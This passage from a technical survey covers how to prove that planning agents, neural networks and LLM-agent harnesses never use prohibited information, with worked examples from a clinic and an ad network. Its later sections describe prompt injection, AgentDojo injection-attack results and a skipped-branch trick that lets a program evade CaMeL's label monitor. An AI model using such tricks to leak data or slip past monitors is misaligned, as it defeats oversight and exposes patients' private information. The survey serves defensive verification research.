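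Someone judging such a proof should therefore focus on the agent's inputs. The code has to replace each observation with its class before any other part of the agent reads it. The initial beliefs must also be the same in both runs. If the network sets them from a stored profile that includes the visitor's gender, the two runs start with different beliefs and the proof fails at its first step.

### Using a tie to carry information

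The theorem supports the cognitive definition of obedience, under which the agent actually plans with m/≡. The behaviourist definition requires only that each log match some optimal strategy for m/≡. Tschantz and colleagues give an example of an agent that meets this requirement but violates noninterference.

They split ad2 into ad2a and ad2b, each of which earns 7 from every visitor, and make the lookup compulsory. Two strategies are now optimal under the quotient: look up and show ad2a, or look up and show ad2b. A network can wait for the result of the lookup, then show ad2a to women and ad2b to men. Each visitor's log matches one of the two optimal strategies, so the network satisfies the behaviourist definition every time. But changing the gender entry changes the ad, and anyone who knows which ad each gender gets can infer a visitor's gender from the ad.

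Tschantz and colleagues reply that this use of gender is not for marketing, because both versions earn the same and choosing between them brings in no extra clicks. The network must have some other purpose, such as passing visitors' genders to a third party. They conclude that the behaviourist definition still prevents the use of prohibited information for the restricted purpose.

This is a fair reply for two versions of ad2, since each does equally well with women and with men. It fails when the options are equally good only on average. Suppose ad2 is unavailable and the lookup is still compulsory. Under the quotient, ad1 and ad3 each have an expected reward of 6 before the discount, so always showing ad1 and always showing ad3 are both optimal. If a network shows ad1 to women and ad3 to men, the log for each visitor again matches an optimal strategy. But the network earns 8.1 per visitor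 instead of 5.4 by using gender for marketing, which the rule prohibits. The behaviourist definition therefore allows this prohibited use when it is applied to one visitor at a time.

Even where the reply holds, an agent may still reveal prohibited information. If the clinic's assistant offered 10:00 to patients without HIV and 10:10 to patients with it, both times might suit the patients equally well. But the assistant would still reveal their status to anyone who knew what the times meant.

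Tschantz and colleagues offer three repairs for an auditor who has enough control over the agent's environment:

- **A single best strategy.** If only one strategy is optimal and free of pointless actions, the agent has no tie to exploit. The clinic could say that the earliest of several equally good slots always wins. The preference has to be large enough for the auditor's calculations to detect.
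- **An optional lookup with a cost.** Under the quotient, looking up gender has no benefit, so a network that pays for it is visibly acting suboptimally. This repair doesn't suit the clinic, whose assistant receives the HIV field in a record that it needs for other reasons.
- **Commitment before the information arrives.** The network has to choose between ad2a and ad2b before it looks the visitor up. This works even when the prohibited information comes bundled with something the agent needs.

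All three repairs also work on the harder example with ad1 and ad3. A simpler option for someone building the agent is to put the tie-breaking rule in the part of the program that sees only merged observations. Theorem 3 then covers the rule along with the rest of the strategy.

### Strategies that use chance

Tschantz and colleagues limit the theorem to deterministic systems because noninterference has several competing definitions for nondeterministic ones. Requiring the same actions in both runs is too strict for an agent that tosses a fair coin between ad2a and ad2b, since two runs can differ by chance alone. Requiring only that the same actions be possible is too weak. O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong, in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, give the example of a program that outputs 0 with probability 0.99 if a secret number is even and 0.01 if it is odd, and otherwise outputs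 1. Both outputs are always possible, but one output is usually enough to tell whether the number is even.

O'Neill and colleagues therefore require every sequence of visible events to have the same probability whatever the holder of the secret does. The proof of Theorem 3 adapts easily if σ(β) gives a probability for each action instead of a single action. For any sequence of actions, two matching runs pass through the same beliefs, so σ gives each action the same probability in both. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of these probabilities, so it is also the same. The random draws must not depend on the prohibited information.

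If the assistant draws an extra pseudorandom number only for patients with HIV, every later draw from the same stream shifts, and someone who can predict the stream may notice. O'Neill and colleagues avoid this by using separate streams for secret and public choices.

Chance also complicates the comparison of fixed input sequences, because people can react to what a system does. Suppose the assistant tosses a coin, shows the result to the laboratory, reads a code that the laboratory enters, and offers an early slot if the two match. For any code fixed in advance, the chance of an early slot is one half. But a laboratory worker who sees the coin before entering the code can choose the slot, and so can signal a patient's HIV status to anyone who sees the slots. Clark and Hunt (2008), in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs*, analyse a program with the same flaw. They prove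 that it cannot occur in deterministic systems, where comparing fixed input sequences gives the same result as considering every way in which users might react. A randomised strategy for the quotient also avoids this flaw if ≡ merges the laboratory's codes, because its choices then can't depend on whether the code matches the coin.

### Strategies learned with the information in view

Many agents learn a strategy from experience instead of computing it from m/≡. Suppose the network learned from full database records to look up each visitor, then show ad1 for "female", ad3 for "male" and ad2 for a blank. To comply without retraining it, its owner now replaces every entry with the same value before the network reads it. The results below assume equal numbers of women and men, all of whom have an entry.

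| Network | What visitors see | Expected reward | Noninterference for gender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned, entries left alone | ad1 for women, ad3 for men | 8.1 | No |
| Learned, every entry replaced with "female" | ad1 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Learned, every entry replaced with a blank | ad2 | 6.3 | Yes |
| Planned with merged observations | ad2, without a lookup | 7 | Yes |

The replacement gives noninterference for the same reason as the theorem. Once both runs receive the same inputs, a deterministic strategy takes the same actions, however the network learned it. But the network's strategy did not come from optimising m/≡, so the network fails the cognitive definition. It also performs worse, because it still makes a lookup that no longer provides any information. If its training included no blank entries, its response to one could be arbitrary.

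If the owner leaves the entries unchanged and trains the network to ignore them, Theorem 3 no longer applies. The proof then requires examining the trained network itself, using the methods in the next section.

If the network keeps updating its strategy from unmerged records during use, one visitor's gender can change the ad that a later visitor sees. Each choice might pass a test that varies only the current visitor's gender, while the whole sequence fails a test that also varies earlier visitors' genders. The proof must therefore specify whether past records are among the inputs that vary. Theorem 3 treats the model and the initial beliefs as fixed, so it doesn't cover any use of gender data to produce them.

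### Opacity

Other research on planners studies opacity, which concerns whether an outside observer can work out a secret. *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* (Shi, Udupa and colleagues, 2025) introduces its subject as "opacity, or non-interference", but the two properties differ.

*Information-Theoretic Opacity-Enforcement in Markov Decision Processes* (Shi, Bu and Fu, 2024) studies a planner that sees the full situation and an observer who sees only part of it but knows the planner's strategy. The secret Z might be whether the planner ended in a certain state. The observer's uncertainty about Z, measured in bits, is H(Z) at the start and H(Z | Y) after seeing the observations Y. The leak is the difference, H(Z) − H(Z | Y). The planner tries to leave the observer as uncertain as possible while keeping its own reward above a set level.

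In the advertising example, gender carries one bit of information if half the visitors are women. Showing ad2 to everyone leaks nothing, while the code based on ad2a and ad2b leaks the whole bit to anyone who can see the ads. If the network followed the code 99% of the time and swapped the ads otherwise, it would leak about 0.92 bits.

An agent can satisfy opacity but violate noninterference. If the observer learns only that the network showed some ad, the network can choose the ad by gender without revealing gender. In Shi, Bu and Fu's setting, the planner may use the secret, including to decide how best to hide it. A purpose restriction forbids that use even if no outside observer could detect it.

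An agent can also satisfy noninterference without satisfying opacity. If the clinic holds a weekly session that only patients with HIV attend, offering a patient that session reveals that the patient has HIV, even if the assistant chose it from the type of visit and never used the HIV field.

Opacity and noninterference are still mathematically related. *Speed Me up if You Can* (2023) describes opacity as in a sense the more general property, because a suitable choice of secret and observer turns a question about noninterference into one about opacity. A tool built for opacity can therefore help prove that an agent obeys a purpose restriction, but only if its user first chooses the secret and observer in this way. A low leakage figure for a different observer is not evidence that the agent ignored the information.

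## Proving it for a finished program or trained strategy

When a finished agent reads the prohibited information directly, the proof has to be about its code or its weights. There are four established techniques for ordinary code: unwinding conditions, security type systems, self-composition and relational program logics. They differ in how much manual work they require and how often they fail to verify a program that complies. Checkers for trained networks mostly adapt self-composition.

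### A controller that leaks through a branch

Suppose the clinic's code for choosing a slot is four lines long. The variables `first` and `last` hold the first and last free slots of the day, and `hiv` is 1 if the patient has HIV and 0 otherwise.

```
1  late := 0
2  if hiv = 1 then late := 1
3  if late = 1 then slot := last else slot := first
4  offer slot
```

`hiv` determines whether `late` changes, and `late` determines which slot the patient gets. This is an implicit flow, in which information passes through the choice of a branch instead of through a copied value. A reviewer who looked only for copying would miss it, because no line copies `hiv` into `slot`.

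Suppose someone repairs the program by changing only `last` to `first` on line 3. The repaired program still branches on HIV status, but it offers every patient the first slot, so it has noninterference. Ideally, a technique would reject the original program and accept the repaired one.

### Unwinding conditions

Goguen and Meseguer introduced unwinding two years after they defined noninterference. It replaces a claim about whole runs with conditions on single steps. John Rushby set out a widely used version in a 1992 report, *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*. The prover chooses a relation that determines when two states of the program match, then shows three things:

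- **Output consistency:** matching states produce the same visible action.
- **Step consistency:** if two states match, they still match after both take the same step.
- **Local respect:** an event that involves only prohibited information, such as the laboratory entering an HIV result, leads to a state that matches the one before it.

Induction on the number of steps then gives noninterference for runs of any length.

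In the clinic's program, each line can count as one step. A relation that matches two states when they are at the same line and agree on everything except `hiv` fails at line 2, which can give the two runs different values of `late`. If the relation also ignores `late`, it fails at line 3, which gives the runs different slots. If it ignores `slot` as well, two matching states lead to different offers at line 4. For the repaired program, the relation that ignores `hiv` and `late` works at every line.

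Finding a suitable relation is the hard part. Eggert, van der Meyden and colleagues write in *The Complexity of Intransitive Noninterference* (2011) that it requires significant human ingenuity, and that someone usually has to guide the theorem prover by hand. A failed attempt doesn't prove that the program leaks, because another relation might work. Unwinding is best suited to systems that run indefinitely, such as servers and operating systems.

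### Security type systems

A security type system uses labels instead of a relation. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) surveys the approach. In the simplest version, each variable is labeled "permitted" or "prohibited". Any value computed from a prohibited variable is also prohibited, and the program may not assign it to a permitted variable. To catch implicit flows, the checker also tracks the conditions around each line. Inside a branch that depends on prohibited information, the program may assign values only to prohibited variables.

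In the original program, `hiv` is prohibited, and line 4 may offer only a permitted value. Line 2 assigns to `late` inside a branch on `hiv`, so `late` must be prohibited. Line 3 assigns to `slot` inside a branch on `late`, so `slot` must be prohibited too. Line 4 then offers a prohibited value, so the checker rejects the program.

The checker rejects the repaired program for the same reason. It considers where an assignment happens, not which value it assigns. It accepts the program if the programmer replaces the first three lines with `slot := first`. The programmer could then add a branch on `hiv` that writes treatment instructions to a separate prohibited variable, and the checker would still accept the program. The assistant could therefore use HIV status for treatment while provably not using it to choose slots.

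Type checking is fast and needs no solver, so it can cover large programs. It works well for someone who is writing the agent or can rewrite it, but less well for judging someone else's unlabelled code, where harmless branches like the one in the repaired program can cause many false alarms.

### Self-composition and relational logics

Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk proposed another approach in 2004 in *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition*. The prover writes the program out twice, renames the variables in the second copy, and adds a check that the results agree. In the clinic, the two copies share `first` and `last` but have separate HIV fields:

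```
run lines 1–3 with hiv,  late,  slot
run lines 1–3 with hiv′, late′, slot′
assert slot = slot′
```

This turns a property of pairs of runs into a property of single runs of a longer program, which ordinary verification tools can check. In the original program, `slot` equals `last` if `hiv` is 1 and `first` otherwise, so the assertion fails exactly when hiv ≠ hiv′ and first ≠ last. A solver might return hiv = 0, hiv′ = 1, first = 10:00 and last = 16:30, which gives a pair of runs that anyone can replay. In the repaired program, both slots equal `first`, so the solver proves that the assertion always holds.

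The proof is harder if the program finds `first` by looping through the calendar. When the two copies run one after the other, a tool may have to work out exactly what the first loop computes before it can show that the second computes the same thing. Terauchi and Aiken found in *Secure Information Flow as a Safety Problem* (2005) that the tools of the time struggled with this, so they interleaved the two copies wherever the code depends only on permitted information.

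Relational program logics let the prover reason about both runs side by side from the start. In the logic that Nick Benton published in 2004, a statement has the form

{P} c ~ c′ {Q}

It means that if the starting states of programs c and c′ satisfy the relation P, and both programs finish, their final states satisfy the relation Q. For noninterference, c and c′ are the same program, P requires the permitted inputs to agree, and Q requires the visible actions to agree. In the calendar loop, the prover only has to show that both runs look at the same entry on each pass, regardless of what the loop finds. Where the runs take different branches, the prover must compare the branches' effects. This approach suits code with many loops and some harmless branching on prohibited information, but someone usually has to supply the relations for the loops.

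This form of the property compares only runs that finish. If the assistant loops forever for patients with HIV and offers everyone else the first slot, no two finished runs differ, so the proof succeeds even though patients with HIV never get an offer. A prover who uses this form therefore has to show separately that the program always finishes.

### Two copies of a network

Labels are of little use inside a trained network, because nearly every internal value depends on nearly every input. But a prover can still compare two copies. Consider a strategy that acts when this score is positive:

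score = 2x − 1 + 0.3g

Here x is a permitted measurement between 0 and 1, and g is a prohibited field equal to 0 or 1. The strategy acts when x is above 0.5 if g is 0, or above 0.35 if g is 1. The prohibited field changes the action exactly when x is above 0.35 and at most 0.5. To find such a case automatically, the prover uses a solver to search for an x between 0 and 1 with 2x − 1 ≤ 0 and 2x − 0.7 > 0. The solver can return x = 0.4, which gives a score of −0.2 when g is 0 and 0.1 when g is 1.

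Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, build this comparison into a single joint network. It takes the permitted inputs once and the protected inputs twice. For the scorer, the joint network multiplies the inputs (g, x, g′) by a matrix that keeps the two copies apart:

| | g | x | g′ | Constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First score | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
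| Second score | 0 | 2 | 0.3 | −1 |

In a deeper network, every later layer also appears twice, and the copies stay separate until a final step compares their decisions. Huang and colleagues prove that the original network treats some pair of inputs differently if and only if the joint network can output "different".

Deeper networks are harder to check because of their nonlinear units. A common type, the ReLU, outputs its input if the input is positive (the unit is "on") and zero otherwise. Once a solver fixes which units are on, the network is linear and easy to analyse. But *n* units have up to 2ⁿ on–off patterns, and the joint network has twice as many units as the original.

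Many verifiers compute bounds on the score instead of checking every pattern. For the scorer, if x is between 0.6 and 1, the score is between 0.2 and 1.3 whatever g is, so the strategy always acts. If x is between 0 and 0.3, the score is between −1 and −0.1, so it never acts. If x is between 0.3 and 0.6, the bounds are −0.4 and 0.5, which don't show whether the strategy acts, so the verifier splits that range and computes bounds for each part. This method is called branch and bound. In a deep network, the computed bounds are often wider than the true range, so the verifier may run out of time on a network that complies.

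### What network verifiers have achieved

Most work on this problem is described as work on fairness. In its strictest form, individual fairness requires a network to make the same decision for two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as race or sex. This is noninterference, with the protected attribute as the prohibited information. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) certifies this property for two networks trained on census data. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks a related property, that similar inputs produce similar outputs.

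| Work | Networks | What each proof covers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues | Five fully connected networks with the protected input disconnected | Every pair in the input domain | Proved 2; the other 3 timed out after 30 minutes |
| Tumlin and colleagues | Hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons, or one of 50 | One person's data, with only the protected attribute changed | Certified 89% and 87% of samples, in under 0.8 seconds each |
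| Fukuda and colleagues | 305 to 9,518 neurons | Pairs of nearby inputs within a set region | Solved 319 of 817 problems, with limits of 7 minutes to 2 hours |

Huang and colleagues made their five networks fair by setting the weights on the protected input to zero. Inspecting these weights is enough to see that the networks ignore the input, but the solver could not prove it for three of them. An owner who can disconnect a prohibited input should therefore do that instead of using the solver. The solver is useful when the network needs the input for another output, such as treatment instructions.

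The same tools are much better at finding violations. Huang and colleagues found a differing pair in 15 of 17 joint networks built from ordinary trained models. Using a solver-guided search, they also found a differing pair in four of six models where random sampling had found no violations.

Tumlin and colleagues did not prove noninterference, which has to hold for every input. Each of their certificates covers one sample, and 11% to 13% of the samples had no certificate. When the researchers also let the other features vary by up to 0.10, the certified share fell to 22% for the smaller network and 27% for the larger one. Their software does not yet support attention, the mechanism at the core of most language models.

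Fukuda and colleagues handle larger networks, but they prove only a limit on how much the output can change, which is weaker than noninterference. Changing g never moves the scorer's output by more than 0.3, but that is enough to cross the threshold and change the action, so a proof of noninterference has to compare the actions themselves.

Their results do show that tracking the difference between the two copies, as relational logics do, can help. On a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, splitting cases by the difference between matching neurons solved 67 problems that the basic method could not, while splitting by individual neurons solved at most 12. The ranking reversed on one set of image classifiers, where splitting by differences solved 23 and the best alternative solved 31.

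Proofs about single runs can cover far larger networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes scaling beyond a few million neurons as the remaining challenge. The "floating-point" in its title refers to another gap. Many proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but the running software rounds them, which could change a decision near a threshold.

If a network fails the check, its owner can try to repair it. The method in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) first adjusts the earlier layers so that similar people produce similar internal values, then uses a solver to find changes to the last layer that guarantee equal decisions. Across nine tests, the average share of people in the full datasets whom the network treated differently fell from 10.56% to 0.43%, and accuracy fell by 2.27 percentage points.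 But the guarantee covers only the 100 people chosen for the repair and inputs similar to theirs, so prohibited information may still affect the repaired network's decisions about other people.

Other researchers plan for verification before training. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts training from a network that a verifier has proved fair for the entire input space. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) uses networks made of logic gates, so a solver for true-or-false formulas can check pairs of inputs.

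### Limits on automatic checking

Eggert and colleagues prove that an algorithm can check Goguen and Meseguer's property in polynomial time for a system with finitely many states. The basic idea is to explore the pairs of states that two matching runs can reach together, of which a system with *n* states has at most *n*². In practice, this is difficult because *n* grows exponentially with the number of fields in a record.

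Some variants of the property are much harder to check. In some systems, prohibited information is allowed to reach the public only through an approved intermediary, such as a component that removes names. Eggert and colleagues prove that one security definition for these systems, TO-security, is undecidable even when the system is finite, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Two other definitions for the same systems have polynomial-time checks, so the choice of definition matters when allowing such exceptions.

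*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that proving a property of a neural network for every input is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time. Comparing two copies is no easier. Suppose a strategy acts only if g is 1 and some network's output is positive. The strategy interferes exactly when that output can be positive, so a fast two-copy check would also quickly determine whether it can, which is a hard problem about a single network. But these limits apply to the worst case, and verifiers have improved rapidly in recent years.

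Noninterference is undecidable for programs in general. For any program R, we can build a new one that runs R, then offers the last slot if `hiv` is 1 and the first slot otherwise. If R finishes, the new program's offer depends on `hiv`, which violates noninterference. If R never finishes, the new program never offers a slot, so it satisfies noninterference. A checker that was right about every program could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

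This does not prevent anyone from proving noninterference for a particular program, or from using a type system, which always gives an answer but rejects some programs that comply. A regulator or customer can therefore require developers to supply a proof before accepting their agent. The developers then have to write code they can prove correct, and nobody has to build a checker that works for every program.

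*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a similar limit for filters on language models. For a model that can produce any string, a filter can block all forbidden outputs and allow all others if and only if an algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. Exact filtering is possible if the outputs have a maximum length, and a monitor that can stop every action can exactly enforce a ban on listed actions. But noninterference cannot be expressed as a list of forbidden outputs, because it depends on comparing pairs of runs.

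### The seL4 kernel

The main precedent for proving noninterference in real software is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and how they exchange messages). In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) proved a form of noninterference for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code. An administrator divides the system into partitions and lists which partitions may send information to which others. The theorem guarantees that a partition's contents depend only on the scheduler and on the partitions allowed to influence it, directly or through others.

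The proof combines unwinding with relational logic. Its unwinding condition requires that a partition's contents after one step depend only on its own earlier contents, the scheduler's state, and the contents of the running partition if that partition may send it information. The researchers checked most of this condition with a relational logic in Benton's style. Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified every step.

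They worked mainly with an abstract specification of the kernel instead of its C code. An earlier proof, which took about 25 person-years, had shown that the code does only what the specification allows. But a specification that leaves choices open, like the rule "offer any free slot", can permit an implementation that uses a secret to make those choices. Murray and colleagues therefore had to remove every open choice that a user could observe. This took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months. The information-flow proof itself took 26, and adding a new scheduler took the other two. Even so, they estimate that proving the property directly for the code would have taken about ten times as much effort.

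Trying to prove the property also revealed leaks that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so one partition could learn whether another still held a reference. The researchers dealt with this by requiring a permanent spare copy of every reference that crosses a partition boundary.

The theorem depends on several conditions and exclusions:

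- **Configuration:** the administrator must set up the partitions correctly and disable all interrupts except the timer. Devices must not access memory directly, and links between partitions must be permanent.
- **Trusted parts:** the 2013 proof assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the startup code and 450 lines of assembly code are correct.
- **Timing:** the proof does not cover leaks through timing, including those that arise from shared caches.
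- **Unmodelled hardware:** if a new processor had extra registers that the kernel never cleared, one partition could leave information there for another, and the proof might still go through.

Later work reduced some of these assumptions. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a proof that the compiled program correctly implements the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler to translate it correctly. Researchers are also trying to prove that seL4 prevents timing leaks through hardware such as caches, but this requires new guarantees about how the hardware behaves.

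The clinic could use seL4 to keep HIV results in one partition and the code that chooses slots in another, with no link between them. But if a single program holds the whole record, seL4's proof does not cover what that program does inside its partition, so the clinic would need a separate proof for the program.

### Proofs written by AI

AI systems can now write many of the individual proofs in a project like this. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a system that proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. A language model trained on existing proofs suggests each step. Isabelle's tools then repair rejected steps, rank the partial proofs and complete parts of the argument when the search stalls. Without this support, language models failed to prove one seL4 theorem that the paper uses as an example, even after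 several rounds of feedback from Isabelle's error messages.

The share of benchmark theorems an AI proves does not measure how much labour it saves, because people had already stated the theorems and designed the specification they depend on. In the 2013 project, about half the effort went into the scheduler and the specification, not the main proof, so a system that proved every theorem automatically would not by itself have removed that half.

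An AI-written proof that a proof checker has accepted requires no more trust than a human-written one. In Isabelle, a small core program checks every step, whoever wrote it. A reviewer of the seL4 proof can therefore leave its 27,756 lines to the checker and concentrate on the theorem and its assumptions.

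## Proving it for an agent built around a language model

The verifiers in the previous section cannot yet handle a large language model, and an agent built around one also has tools and a memory. Researchers therefore prove properties of the harness, the ordinary program that builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls and keeps its memory. Most use information-flow control, in which the harness labels data, carries the labels through every computation, and uses them to block forbidden actions.

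These proofs treat the model as an arbitrary function from prompts to responses. Any token in a prompt (a word or part of a word) may affect any token in the response, and no method can reliably determine which ones did. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) concludes that, for now, a response has to inherit the labels of everything in the prompt. If the clinic's assistant puts a patient's whole record into one prompt, even a greeting the model writes in response counts as derived from the HIV field. Because the proof does not depend on how the model behaves, it still holds if the model is replaced or an attacker controls every response.

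The drawback is label explosion, in which nearly everything ends up with the strictest label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each input. Siddiqui and colleagues proposed finding the messages that influenced a response and regenerating the response from only those messages. Either method could let an agent do more, but neither proves that the HIV field had no effect. With the second method, for instance, the field could still influence which messages the harness keeps.

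### Purposes as labels

A confidentiality label often lists the people who may read the data. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article about adding labels to the company's agent software, gives the example of an agent that answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco, who may not see the figures yet, has also emailed Alex. Only people who may read both emails may read a reply that draws on both. Alex and Priya may read the first, and Alex and Marco may read the second, so only Alex may read the reply. The agent therefore can't decide on its own to send it to Marco.

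For a purpose restriction, the label can list purposes instead of people. Databases with purpose-based access control already attach purposes to data. When data mix, an agent's harness also has to keep only the purposes that appear on every list, and check the result before each tool call. Suppose the clinic recognises three purposes and its rule is that HIV status is "not for choosing slots".

| Data | Purposes it may serve |
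| --- | --- |
| Calendar, patient's message, rest of the record | scheduling, treatment, billing |
| HIV field | treatment, billing |
| Anything the model writes after reading all of these | treatment, billing |

The clinic also gives each tool a purpose. The harness allows a call only if the tool's purpose appears in the label of every argument and in the label of the conversation that led to the call. The tool `offer_slot` is for scheduling, so the harness blocks it once the conversation includes the HIV field. The tool `send_instructions` is for treatment and still works.

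An "only for treatment" rule would give the HIV field the label {treatment}. If the clinic adds a purpose, such as research, this label excludes it automatically. The label for a "not for" rule should include the new purpose, so someone has to add it.

The tool's purpose must come from someone the model can't influence. If the model could state the purpose of its own calls, it could describe a slot offer as "treatment" and pass the check. Microsoft lets the people who run a tool supply its labels and policy. To add a tool to Microsoft's experimental gateway, someone has to describe the structure of the tool's output, write a function that carries labels from arguments to results, and write or choose a policy. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead derives a permission from the user's authenticated request and limits it by purpose, resource, budget and expiry, among other things. Nothing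 the model writes can create or widen that permission. The clinic's rule doesn't depend on what a patient asks for, so a fixed purpose for each tool is simpler.

General tools make this harder. A `send_message` tool could send either an appointment slot or treatment instructions, so the clinic should split it into two tools, one for each. If the assistant put both into one message, the call would serve both purposes, so the harness would have to block it.

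Checking the purpose only when the agent asks for data is not enough. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that turns the user's request into a short-lived certificate limiting which tools the agent can use. The paper notes that the certificate doesn't prove that every later use of the data is permitted. As with purpose-based access control in databases, an assistant allowed to read the HIV field for treatment could still use it to pick a slot.

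### Why protection against prompt injection is not enough

Most research on labels for agents aims to stop prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions contained in text that the agent should only read, such as an email. Prompt injection is an integrity problem because it lets untrusted data influence what the agent does. A purpose restriction concerns confidentiality, and the clinic can violate it even when there is no attacker and every record is accurate.

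The same harness can track both kinds of label, but a policy written to stop prompt injection may be wrong for a purpose restriction. Microsoft's example policy for posting to a Teams channel allows any message that the agent wrote in a trusted context, even if some members of the channel aren't permitted to read the content. Microsoft reasons that an injected instruction cannot have caused such a release. If the clinic copied this policy, the assistant could use HIV status to choose slots whenever it had read only trusted data.

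*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a more suitable policy, called permitted flow, under which an agent may send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The clinic needs the same check, but with purposes instead of readers. It also has to list offering a slot among the calls that need checking, because the policy automatically allows calls that count as inconsequential.

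### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a harness built at Microsoft. A loop passes each new message to the planner, which in FIDES is ordinary code. The planner returns one of three actions: query the model with the conversation so far, call a tool, or finish with a reply. The loop labels every message, argument and result. The model's response inherits the label of the whole conversation it came from, and a tool's result inherits the labels of the call, the arguments and any stored data the tool may have read.

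FIDES avoids label explosion by keeping restricted values out of the conversation. With purpose labels, it could run the clinic's assistant as follows:

1. The assistant reads the record. The HIV field has a stricter label than the conversation, so the harness stores the value in a variable and shows the model only its name, `#hiv`.
2. The model chooses a slot. Its conversation doesn't contain the value, so the label still includes scheduling and the harness allows `offer_slot`.
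3. The model asks a quarantined model, a separate language model without tools, to draft instructions from the record and `#hiv`. The harness stores the draft in a new variable with the label {treatment, billing}.
4. The model calls `send_instructions` with the name of that variable, and the harness fills in the text.

The harness should hide blank HIV fields too. The model can also request a hidden value, but this adds it to the conversation and makes the conversation's label more restrictive.

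*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives conflicting descriptions of what FIDES guarantees. The introduction says that FIDES has a noninterference theorem for one particular agent loop, but the paper later describes the confidentiality guarantee as explicit secrecy, a weaker property. Costa and colleagues' own paper supports the later description, since they claim explicit secrecy and reject noninterference as too restrictive.

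Costa and colleagues assume that the model is deterministic when they define explicit secrecy. Let *g* be the combined effect on stored data of the tool calls in a run that starts from data *d*₁. Explicit secrecy requires that, for any *d*₁ and *d*₂ that agree on everything unrestricted, *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) also agree on everything unrestricted. They argue only informally that the labelled loop has this property. The only lemma they prove is that combining the effects of the individual steps gives the data at the end of the run.

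The definition applies the same calls to both sets of data, although the agent might have made different calls if it had started from *d*₂. Suppose the clinic's model asks to see `#hiv`, then calls `offer_slot` with `#last` if the patient has HIV and `#first` otherwise. Both variables hold times from the calendar, so the label of each argument includes scheduling. FIDES's example confidentiality policy checks only the arguments, so both calls pass. Explicit secrecy holds because changing the HIV field would not change the effect of either call, but noninterference fails because the field determines which call the agent makes. The four-line program in the previous section has the same implicit flow, but here the model does the branching.

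FIDES already computes the label needed to detect this, since every call carries the label of the conversation that produced it. Costa and colleagues don't require that check for confidentiality because it would block almost every public action by an agent that had read anything secret. The clinic needs that restriction, because once the model has seen the HIV field, it must not choose a slot in that conversation.

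Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated workplaces and 36 injection tasks, which use planted text to try to redirect the agent. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and no checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks on, none succeeded against either. These counts exclude cases that the researchers judged AgentDojo had scored wrongly. The table shows the share of user tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

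| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Basic, with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

With checks on, FIDES's task completion rate was on average 8 percentage points higher than the basic agent's. The gap grew to 16 points with o1, a stronger reasoning model, which made better use of the variables. But these results are mainly about integrity. AgentDojo comes without labels, so the researchers added their own. In the tests, FIDES created variables only to hide untrusted data, not confidential data, so the results don't show how well it would keep an HIV field out of a decision.

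### The branch that a program skips

In CaMeL, a harness by Debenedetti and colleagues, a privileged model gets only the user's request and writes a program for the task instead of choosing one tool call at a time. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call tools. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and tracks labels, including those of the conditions that the program branches on. It would therefore block a program that offers the last slot directly inside a branch on `hiv`.

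Garby and colleagues show that a program can get around this. Their example leaks whether a bank balance is above a threshold, and the same trick works in the clinic:

```
1  a := 1;  late := 1
2  if hiv = 1 then a := 0
3  if a = 1 then late := 0
4  if late = 1 then offer last else offer first
```

CaMeL restricts a variable's label only when the program actually assigns to it. Here "permitted" means that the label includes scheduling.

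| Line | Patient with HIV | Patient without HIV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | `a` becomes 0, now prohibited | skipped; `a` stays 1, permitted |
| 3 | skipped; `late` stays 1, permitted | `late` becomes 0, permitted |
| 4 | offers the last slot | offers the first slot |

The value of `late` always equals the value of `hiv`, yet `late` is labeled "permitted" in both runs. A monitor that watches only one run can't label an assignment that the run skips. The security researcher J. S. Fenton described this kind of leak in 1974.

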